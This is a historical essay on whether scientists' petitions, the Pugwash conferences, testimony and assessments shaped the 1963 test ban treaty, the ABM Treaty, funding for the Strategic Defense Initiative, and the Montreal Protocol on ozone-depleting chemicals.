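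The historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how American physicists were divided over a ban. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence led a small but influential group that wanted to continue testing. The President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included Hans Bethe, recommended a ban. Bethe's main argument was that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that more testing would only help the Soviet Union catch up. This was a better argument to put to a president during an arms race than Pauling's estimate of future birth defects from fallout.

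The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but underground ones were much harder because they look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts had measurements from only one underground test, a small American one called Rainier. They still concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. Diplomatic negotiations began on 31 October, and within days the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing. The voluntary moratorium lasted almost three years.

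Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report and helped organise Pugwash, hoped that scientists of all countries would now be able to find a common language. Pugwash depended on the same idea. That hope ended after US seismologists studied data from several more underground tests, which the United States had carried out in October 1958, just before the moratorium. They concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought.

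The two sides met again in late 1959 and fitted different formulas to the same measurements. With *Y* as the size of the explosion in kilotons and *M* as the seismic magnitude it produces, the formulas were:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton bomb, log *Y* is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists expected 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference affected how many earthquakes monitors would have to distinguish from a one-kiloton test. The American figures implied about 25,000 a year. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000, and the Soviet scientists now estimated 3,000.

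A second dispute was about whether a country could cheat by hiding its tests. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If they were right, a country could hide an explosion twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet delegation rejected the theory as speculation.

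Barth finds that the scientists divided along national lines on almost every disputed point, including which instruments to trust and which readings to leave out. Bethe, on the American team, showed some independence by defending the cavity theory even though he supported a ban and the theory made one harder to get. The talks ended without agreement, and uncertainty about underground tests remained the main technical obstacle to a complete ban. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later blamed the failure to get a treaty in 1960 on what he called "the American 'big hole' obsession".

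### From renewed testing to the treaty

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 with a long series of atmospheric tests. President John F. Kennedy immediately authorised underground American tests, but he took six months to decide whether to resume atmospheric ones. Jacobson and Stein describe a bitter argument inside his administration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the State Department were opposed, and Macmillan pleaded for one more attempt at a treaty. Bethe had changed his mind, and in January 1962 he said publicly that a test ban alone was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue".

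Kennedy announced in March 1962 that the United States would resume atmospheric testing unless the Soviet Union first agreed to a treaty. He was deeply troubled by fallout, and he limited the series to tests he thought essential and that could not be done underground. It included no very large bombs, though partly because the military had no pressing need for them. Opponents of testing had stressed public opposition at home and abroad, but this could also work against them. Kennedy argued in his speech that Soviet leaders would attribute American restraint to "our fear of world opinion".

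During the same argument, some officials, including John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, suggested getting round the problem of inspection by banning only tests in the atmosphere, which each country could detect with its own instruments. The Defense and State Departments objected, and Kennedy offered a complete ban instead. In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both.

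Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev then tried again for a complete ban, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. The Americans wanted at least eight, according to von Hippel, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

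### What the treaty changed

The treaty moved testing underground but did not reduce it for long. In 1957, the last full year before the moratorium, the nuclear powers carried out about 55 tests, almost all above ground. In 1962, after the moratorium collapsed, they carried out nearly 180, about two-thirds of them above ground. In 1964 they carried out about 60, and only one of them, China's first bomb, was above ground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground, most of them after the treaty.

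For this reason von Hippel calls it "an environmental, not an arms-control Treaty". Jacobson and Stein, writing three years after it was signed, called it the first major formal arms control agreement of the Cold War. Both descriptions are accurate, but von Hippel's better reflects the treaty's effects. The treaty greatly reduced new fallout, while the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing warheads. An international treaty banning all tests did not come until 1996.

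Even the environmental success was incomplete. Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009) notes that neither France nor China signed, and that China was a little over a year from its first nuclear explosion. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### How much credit the petition deserves

Pauling's petition passes the first of the four tests because it came before the decision. The documentary evidence that it influenced the decision is much weaker. The one clear presidential reaction is Eisenhower's complaint. Pauling was still picketing outside the White House in 1962, and Jacobson and Stein's account of the debate under Kennedy gives far more space to advisers, military chiefs and Macmillan than to petitioners.

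The rival explanations for the treaty are strong, and each accounts for a different part of the outcome. Government scientists supplied the technical case for a ban, and officials worked out the version that needed no inspections. People who wanted new weapons could accept the treaty because it still allowed underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis helps explain the date, since Khrushchev rejected a similar offer a few weeks before the crisis and accepted one nine months after. His worsening quarrel with China probably mattered too.

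Public fear of fallout best explains why governments cared so much about tests in the atmosphere, and scientists had a large part in creating that fear. The danger was invisible, and without calculations like Rotblat's and the evidence from children's teeth, few people outside the Pacific would have known that tests affected them. The National Library of Medicine says that the two superpowers were "bowing to increased pressure" when they signed the test ban treaty, though this fits the United States and Britain better than the Soviet Union, where the public had little say.

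The scientists' research and public explanations probably mattered more than their signatures on Pauling's petition. The petition had a narrower effect, which was to make it hard for officials to suggest that only a few cranks were worried. Without it, there would still have been the fear of fallout, the missile crisis and the proposal to ban atmospheric tests. A similar treaty would probably have followed, perhaps a little later. The Nobel committee took a more generous view of Pauling's influence and gave him the 1962 peace prize in October 1963, on the day the treaty came into force.

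Unlike Pauling in Washington, Sakharov had access to his country's leaders, but Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer large tests. Von Hippel concludes that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and the test ban supports this. But the ban addressed only the fallout that frightened people, and once the fallout stopped, there was much less pressure to end underground testing.

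### The claims made for Pugwash

Some people credit the Pugwash conferences with more influence on the treaty than any petition. British Pugwash (2025) says the conferences have been "widely credited with laying the foundations" for the treaty. The organisation is describing its own success, but some historians also take the claim seriously.

The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the research for a project funded by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. According to Karnofsky's summary in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), Rubinson found that historians associate Pugwash especially with the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. He also cited people closely involved in both negotiations who gave the conferences direct credit. Karnofsky thought this was a fairly strong case for influence, but noted that a literature review is less detailed than a case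 study.

If the claim is right, the influence cost little. The American Pugwash group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually had about half that. The central organisation had distanced itself from Eaton because his friendliness towards Khrushchev was damaging its reputation for neutrality, and it then struggled to replace his money.

The evidence is hard to check, however. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, attributes this to the privacy of the meetings, the complexity of the organisation and its lack of an archive. Kraft and colleagues add that many relevant government papers are still classified. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Lodovica Clavarino, a reviewer in the forum with Evangelista, points out that Rotblat himself wrote much of the early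 history. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, call its impact on world politics "modest".

In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, reported to the Academy of Sciences on the movement's first fifteen years. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, shows that he listed the 1963 treaty and five others among the agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. The report looks like the kind of evidence of influence that is usually missing, but Millionshchikov had every reason to be generous to Pugwash because, as Evangelista notes elsewhere, he was trying to justify continued government support.

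Pugwash's most specific contribution to the negotiations came from a private conference in London in September 1962, where American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". These could monitor for underground tests without foreign inspectors having to live in the country. Soviet negotiators made the idea part of their official position that winter. The black boxes were intended for a complete ban, though, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

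## Missile defence: the ABM debate and the pledge to refuse research money

Private talks between American and Soviet scientists may have mattered more for missile defence than for the test ban. American scientists campaigned twice against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Between 1967 and 1972 they relied mainly on testimony and private talks, and the superpowers eventually signed a treaty. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of researchers signed a pledge to refuse money from President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, but its budget kept growing.

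### How an attacker can overwhelm a defence

A defence of cities has to stop almost every warhead. If an attacker sends 1,000 and the defence destroys 95 per cent of them, 50 still get through. The attacker can also add decoys. If the defender cannot tell *D* decoys from *W* real warheads and fires *k* interceptors at each object, it needs *k*(*W* + *D*) interceptors. A light decoy costs far less than an interceptor, so the attacker can stay ahead for a fraction of what the defender spends.

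This argument depends on the decoys working, and would be much weaker if a defender had a cheap way to pick them out. The argument is also weaker for missile silos, because a defender needs to save only enough missiles to retaliate. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1985 that existing or nearly ready technology could protect a fraction of America's land-based missiles, but that no defence could save nearly all of the population from a determined Soviet attack. One of the office's analysts summarised these findings in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986).

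The first Soviet system showed how a defence could make things worse. The Soviet Union began placing interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and eventually built 64. According to von Hippel, the United States responded with missiles that carried several warheads each, adding thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

### The suburbs, the Senate and the treaty

In 1967 Richard Nixon made an alleged gap in missile defence a campaign issue, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed to build a national system. The army decided to put interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and residents objected to having them nearby. Von Hippel thinks Congress began listening to the system's scientific critics only after the public became involved.

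When Nixon became president, he moved the planned sites away from the cities to protect missile silos instead. In 1969 Hans Bethe and other physicists testified against the system at Senate hearings, and that August it survived in the Senate by a single vote. Moving the sites should have satisfied suburban residents, so the close vote suggests that the technical criticism and the system's cost also influenced senators. But the United States gave up its plans for a larger system only in 1972, when Nixon traded them for limits on the Soviet one. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

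The Soviet government had changed its mind by then. In June 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences. Von Hippel credits this change to a Soviet–American group that met after Pugwash conferences, chaired by the chemist Paul Doty and by Millionshchikov of Soviet Pugwash. In his account, the American members convinced their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders.

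The first step is easier to believe than the second. The best available evidence for the second is Millionshchikov's 1972 report, which credited Pugwash with the ABM Treaty as well as the test ban. According to the passages that Evangelista quotes, participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible, but this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone there. A Politburo minute repeating the scientists' argument would be much stronger evidence.

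Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Evangelista mentions the cost of the arms race, fear of war and the rough equality of the two arsenals. Once the United States had its own system to bargain with, Soviet leaders could want limits on it without accepting any theory about why defences were dangerous. But Evangelista also notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because they were respected, whereas American scientists had to compete for access. The talks may well have helped, since the argument made there gave Soviet leaders a respectable reason to do something that also saved money.

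### The pledge against Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. Its managers set up an office under James Ionson to bring in universities. According to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985), Ionson claimed that academic participation would add prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous". Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected that this would turn universities into political instruments.

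In the summer of 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, began circulating petitions that answered Ionson directly. Thomsen (2018) reprints the joint text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous" and argued that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible. They argued that a more limited system would speed up the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They also warned that the money could bring secrecy to campuses, and that researchers who took it would lend their institutions' names to the programme. They therefore pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting SDI.

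By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* quotes a September 1986 report that the signers included 57 per cent of professors in the top 20 physics departments. The drive then slowed, and in early 1988 Science for the People's *Science and the Military* put the American total at just over 7,000.

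The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. The pledge therefore matched most physicists' opinion of SDI, but many of them would still have let the research continue.

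SDI's supporters organised too. About 90 scientists, half of them physicists, joined the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World under Frederick Seitz. In May 1986 its spokesman, Martin Hoffert, told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise to hastily oppose" the programme at such an early stage. A statement from a November 1985 seminar called defence "morally preferable" to relying on the threat of retaliation.

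The call to wait for the evidence was a reasonable objection to confident predictions about lasers. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate, had already refused to sign another anti-SDI statement for this reason. But the call was a weaker answer to the argument about decoys and extra warheads, which applied whatever weapon the defence used.

The public was not paying close attention. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans in a CBS News/New York Times poll thought a Star Wars system could work, and in November 58 per cent still did. Gronlund later asked almost 300 peace activists at a conference in Texas about the boycott, and fewer than half had heard of it.

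### The budget

If the pledge worked, Congress should have become less willing to fund missile defence after it began. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the requests and appropriations below, in billions of dollars. The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Request | Appropriation | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
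| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |

Congress had already cut the 1985 request by more than a fifth before anyone signed the pledge. In 1987, the first budget year to begin after the pledge had spread nationally, the share of the request that Congress granted fell by nine percentage points. The pledge may have contributed to this fall, but the administration had also asked for 30 per cent more than the year before. The appropriation rose every year until 1990, but Congress provided only $14.7 billion for 1985–1989, compared with the $26 billion five-year programme the administration had proposed.

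The federal deficit is a rival explanation for the shortfall. A new law required Congress to reduce it, and in March 1986 the Senate Budget Committee voted to cut $25 billion from the $311.6 billion defence request, Physics Today reported. That was 8 per cent, whereas SDI lost a third of its 1987 request, so the deficit cannot be the whole explanation. But a programme that is due to grow quickly is easy to cut, because legislators can refuse it money without closing anything. Hale (1987), a Congressional Budget Office official, testified that SDI had risen from 4 to 9 per cent of the Pentagon's research budget in three years and would leave less money for other projects if the plans went ahead.

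Opponents in Congress had their own arguments before the pledge existed. In the spring of 1985 they pointed out that SDI had spent only 2.5 per cent of that year's money in five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program’s Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* (1985).

The American Physical Society's study of laser and particle-beam weapons, a separate effort, was under way by July 1985. It was closer to a scientific assessment than to a petition. Published in April 1987, it concluded that it would take at least another decade of intensive research to find out whether such weapons could ever provide an effective defence. The study came too late for the 1987 budget, and Congress granted about the same share of the 1988 request as it had the year before. The administration then asked for less than it had the previous year for the first time, but by then Congress had cut four requests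 in a row.

Concern for the ABM Treaty led Congress to press for limits on SDI tests in 1987. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, said such limits could effectively kill the programme. The pledge also mentioned existing treaties, but legislators who wanted to protect the ABM Treaty would have known about it without the boycott. The earlier campaign had left SDI's opponents with a legal argument, based on the treaty, as well as a technical one.

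The interviews in Science for the People give the best evidence that the pledge had some effect. A congressional aide could not separate its effect from that of other scientific criticism but said "it all adds up". The magazine supported the boycott and was inclined to exaggerate the success of such protests. For example, it credited the Göttingen declaration of 1957 with killing a West German bomb project, although the government had already renounced making nuclear weapons. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, is a more persuasive witness than the magazine. In 1986 he complained that opponents were signing people up and that this was "having a lot of impact". He had no reason to exaggerate the boycott's influence, but he seems to have meant its effect on the political argument.

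This evidence suggests that the pledge made some legislators more comfortable cutting a programme they already wanted to cut, but did not give them a lasting reason to oppose it. Congress voted SDI a record $4.15 billion for 1992, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that longtime Democratic critics of the programme had helped.

The clearest policy change was at Cornell. Physics Today reported that as the campaign spread there, the university began requiring researchers who applied for SDI money to state that Cornell did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. This met two of the petitioners' concerns while leaving their colleagues free to apply.

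### Refusing money and signing a warning

Shortly before the pledge, in May 1985, more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences signed an appeal for a ban on weapons in space, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Signing the appeal did not commit them to giving anything up, whereas signers of the pledge could lose research grants. A professor quoted in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) thought that turning down the money "probably will hurt them". In principle, this makes a refusal more convincing than an appeal, because people rarely give up income for a view they hold lightly.

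The pledge was more convincing when it came from researchers who could have received SDI money. Many physicists worked on subjects that SDI was unlikely to fund, so they gave up little by signing. The people with the most to lose were often engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported. The number of researchers who turned down an actual offer would be a better measure of commitment than the number of signatures.

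Refusing research money also put pressure on colleagues in a way that a warning did not. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about SDI but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research. The organisers could reply that each person was free to refuse or accept the money, though that freedom may have felt limited in a department where most people had signed.

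The boycott largely failed to deny SDI the researchers it needed, because others took the money. The budget of Ionson's office rose from $28 million in 1985 to $111 million in 1986, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Robert Krinsky calculated in Science for the People that total SDI funding to universities rose more than fivefold in 1986 and fell by about a quarter in 1987. Refusals may have contributed to the fall, but the totals do not show whether SDI was short of willing researchers or had set aside less for universities.

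Some researchers who accepted SDI money had little interest in missile defence. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an engineer at Cornell, used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Ionson had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but after many of them refused, he argued that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one".

Simon Worden, an assistant to Abrahamson, said that very little SDI research was basic research anyway. Much of the work was done in industry and government laboratories, whose staff usually had little control over where their funding came from. Refusing SDI money could mean resigning, which is what critics urge employees of AI companies to do today. When some of the laboratory staff organised in 1986, they left out the pledge so that signers could keep their jobs. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*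 (1986), which about 2,100 people signed, asked legislators to limit SDI to exploratory research.

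## Ozone: regulation built on scientific assessments

Physicists collected thousands of signatures against SDI, but its budget kept growing. The scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer seem to have collected none, yet their warning led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a far stricter treaty than the test ban or the ABM Treaty. By 2017 it had ended 99 per cent of world production of the chemicals it covers.

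*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives a detailed timeline of the dispute, written by participants. It lists no petition or open letter from scientists, and it reports that few scientists publicly backed the first warning about these chemicals in 1974. The closest thing to a mass appeal on the timeline came in 1986, when 79 European and American environmental groups called for an end to the chemicals within ten years. Scientists may have signed a letter that is now forgotten, but if so, it probably had little effect.

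### Two chemists and the spray can

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many of them. Some CFCs last for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

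Molina and Rowland held a press conference that September. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, says they called for a complete ban on releasing CFCs, while Andersen and colleagues describe a call to boycott and ban CFC spray cans. They warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Only two scientists made this appeal, but unlike Russell's manifesto, it was something ordinary people could act on at once, by buying deodorant without CFCs.

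The warning quickly became a public issue. Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975) reported that legislators had held hearings and introduced bills. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* notes that a popular television comedy took up the subject in February 1975. In June, Oregon banned CFC aerosols, effective 1977, and S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays.

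The industry fought back. A trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, but promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). Richard Benedick, who later became the chief US ozone negotiator, says the market for CFC sprays collapsed before any government regulation. That is true of federal rules, though companies could already see regulation coming from Oregon and from bills in Congress.

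The federal government moved more slowly. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in 1975 a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs if a National Academy of Sciences study confirmed the task force's findings. In October 1976, after the Academy had reported, the Food and Drug Administration proposed an "orderly transition" away from CFC aerosols. The task force's condition is good documentary evidence of the assessment's influence, because officials said in advance that their decision would depend on it.

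In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols, and US production of these sprays fell by nearly 95 per cent. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted bans too, but the European Community relied mainly on voluntary codes, even though its member governments had access to the same research. Sunstein attributes the difference to a less interested public and to the influence of producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), whose exports earned the country foreign currency.

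### The stall and the ozone hole

Regulation slowed in the early 1980s when assessments predicted less ozone loss, as one would expect if assessments influence policy. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules beyond aerosols and eventually ban all CFCs, after an Academy report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. The Academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The EPA's plan stalled and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1982 some American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols had they known in 1977 what they had since learned.

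The lower estimates were only part of the reason. Two years before the first of these estimates appeared, voters had elected Reagan, who had little enthusiasm for new regulation. Public interest had also faded once most spray cans no longer contained CFCs.

In 1983, under a new head of the EPA, the United States began asking other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans refused, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring but required no cuts.

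Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Farman gave press conferences and confidently blamed CFCs, although he had no proof. The year before, a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had published unusually low ozone readings from another Antarctic station. Neither he nor his colleagues took the readings to policymakers, and the findings had little effect. The British paper had the advantage of almost three decades of readings, but Farman's willingness to speak to the press probably mattered too.

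The "ozone hole" became a focusing event even though the loss had been building up for years. NASA's satellite images made it look like sudden damage to the planet. NASA and the World Meteorological Organization also led a scientific assessment by about 150 researchers, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages and concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone.

The dispute also affected research funding. CFC manufacturers eventually spent at least $20 million on independent studies. In 1985 the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped financing the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, says that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding because they wanted the question settled one way or the other.

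### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

In September 1986 DuPont and an alliance of American CFC producers and users accepted the idea of international limits. Formal negotiations began that December. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals. Opponents inside the administration tried to weaken the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan decided in favour of strong controls.

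The United States wanted cuts of 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted a freeze. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed a treaty that set a compromise cut of 50 per cent and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Falkner describes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* how governments then tightened the limits. In the table, halons are chemicals containing bromine, HCFCs are substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs are substitutes that do almost no damage to ozone but warm the climate.

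| Year | Step | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US aerosol ban | US production of CFC sprays down nearly 95% |
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Five CFCs down 50% by 1998; three halons frozen from 1992 |
| 1990 | London revision | The five CFCs ended by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen revision | Most CFCs ended by 1996, halons by 1994 |
| 1995 | Vienna revision | HCFCs ended by 2020, with ten more years to service old equipment |
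| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | HFCs gradually reduced |

These are the deadlines for industrialised countries. Developing countries had more time, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The strongest evidence against CFCs came after the treaty was signed. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced that they had found high levels of chlorine in the stratosphere and the worst seasonal ozone loss on record. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group organised by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. The US Senate had unanimously approved the treaty the day before, so the report cannot explain that vote. It had a clearer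 effect on DuPont, which announced on 24 March that it would stop making CFCs.

### The assessment panels

The Montreal negotiators expected governments to revise the treaty as they learned more. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, set up four standing panels of experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Governments could not censor the panels' findings. The technology panel included people from industry and the armed forces, mainly from organisations that had already promised to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. These members knew the practical difficulties of doing so and had less reason than most to exaggerate them.

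The panels tell governments how much damage to expect from each chemical and how soon users could manage without it. When governments then meet, they can agree by consensus to speed up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, without waiting for each country to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. Five amendments expanded the list from eight chemicals to almost 100.

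In 1989 the science panel's findings led UNEP to call a complete phase-out "of paramount importance", and the technology panel found that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. The London meeting then agreed to phase them out by that year. Others had proposed this target before the panels did. DuPont had accepted a phase-out in March 1988, and Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, followed in December. By March 1989 the European Community and the United States had endorsed 2000 as the deadline.

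The evidence that the panels influenced policy is stronger for the next revision. In 1991 the technology panel predicted that CFC use would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of schedule, and that nearly all of it could end between 1995 and 1997. The following year, governments moved the deadline to 1996. New measurements of ozone loss also supported an earlier deadline, and DuPont was by then urging the EPA to move faster.

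Sometimes the experts' advice favoured delay. In 1995 the technology and economics panel concluded that ending HCFCs by 2015 was technically possible but would be too expensive, because cooling equipment already in use would last well past that date. Governments chose 2020 and allowed another ten years for servicing existing equipment. Environmental groups complained that the decision suited industry.

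Some later limits began with papers by a small group of researchers. Andersen and colleagues say that a 2007 paper led governments to phase out HCFCs sooner, and that a 2009 paper led to the Kigali Amendment. Stephen Andersen co-wrote the 2009 paper, so this account may overstate the papers' influence.

### Science or substitutes?

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials with influencing both the timing and the strictness of the rules. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 and on UNEP and State Department files. The study found that members of the community persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Haas considered their influence on the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices facing other governments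 and companies, most important. Interviews conducted just after a diplomatic success may overstate the participants' influence, but DuPont's internal decisions give Haas some support.

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence using models and assumptions like those in the international assessment. They found that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that the world should cap production. McFarland later became the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and as soon as the panel reported, he and Steed recommended winding down CFC production. Both men fit Haas's description of experts who share methods and have access to the people in charge.

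Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to DuPont's financial interests. DuPont's two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and smaller rivals would struggle to make them. But customers would not pay the higher price while cheap CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

DuPont probably did not already have a substitute ready, although European producers suspected it did. The company had abandoned its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and revived it only in 1986. In early 1989 it was still promising to start commercial production of a leading substitute for refrigerators by the end of 1990.

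Low profits do not explain the timing either, because profits were also low when DuPont was fighting regulation. By 1986 CFC production was growing again, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and Steed thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Maxwell and Briscoe accept that science and the threat of regulation also mattered. DuPont's commercial interests best explain why it preferred an international treaty to rules for the United States alone. Because of the aerosol ban, American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market while their European competitors continued as before.

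DuPont's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs is harder to interpret. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be literally true, since DuPont had worked out the commercial case two years earlier. CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue. Still, DuPont acted within days of the panel's report, so the assessment probably determined the timing of the announcement, even if managers already expected to leave the CFC business eventually.

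Falkner argues that companies had even more influence after 1987, because governments depended on them to find replacements. The electronics and refrigeration industries faced the same treaty and the same evidence but responded differently. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, and world use of the CFC they relied on fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Technology affected how fast each industry moved, but without the treaty neither would have had much reason to hurry.

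Benedick points out that governments acted on little proof. During the Montreal negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone outside the polar regions. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. The American aerosol ban had rested on even less evidence. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled telling the president they should take out "an insurance policy".

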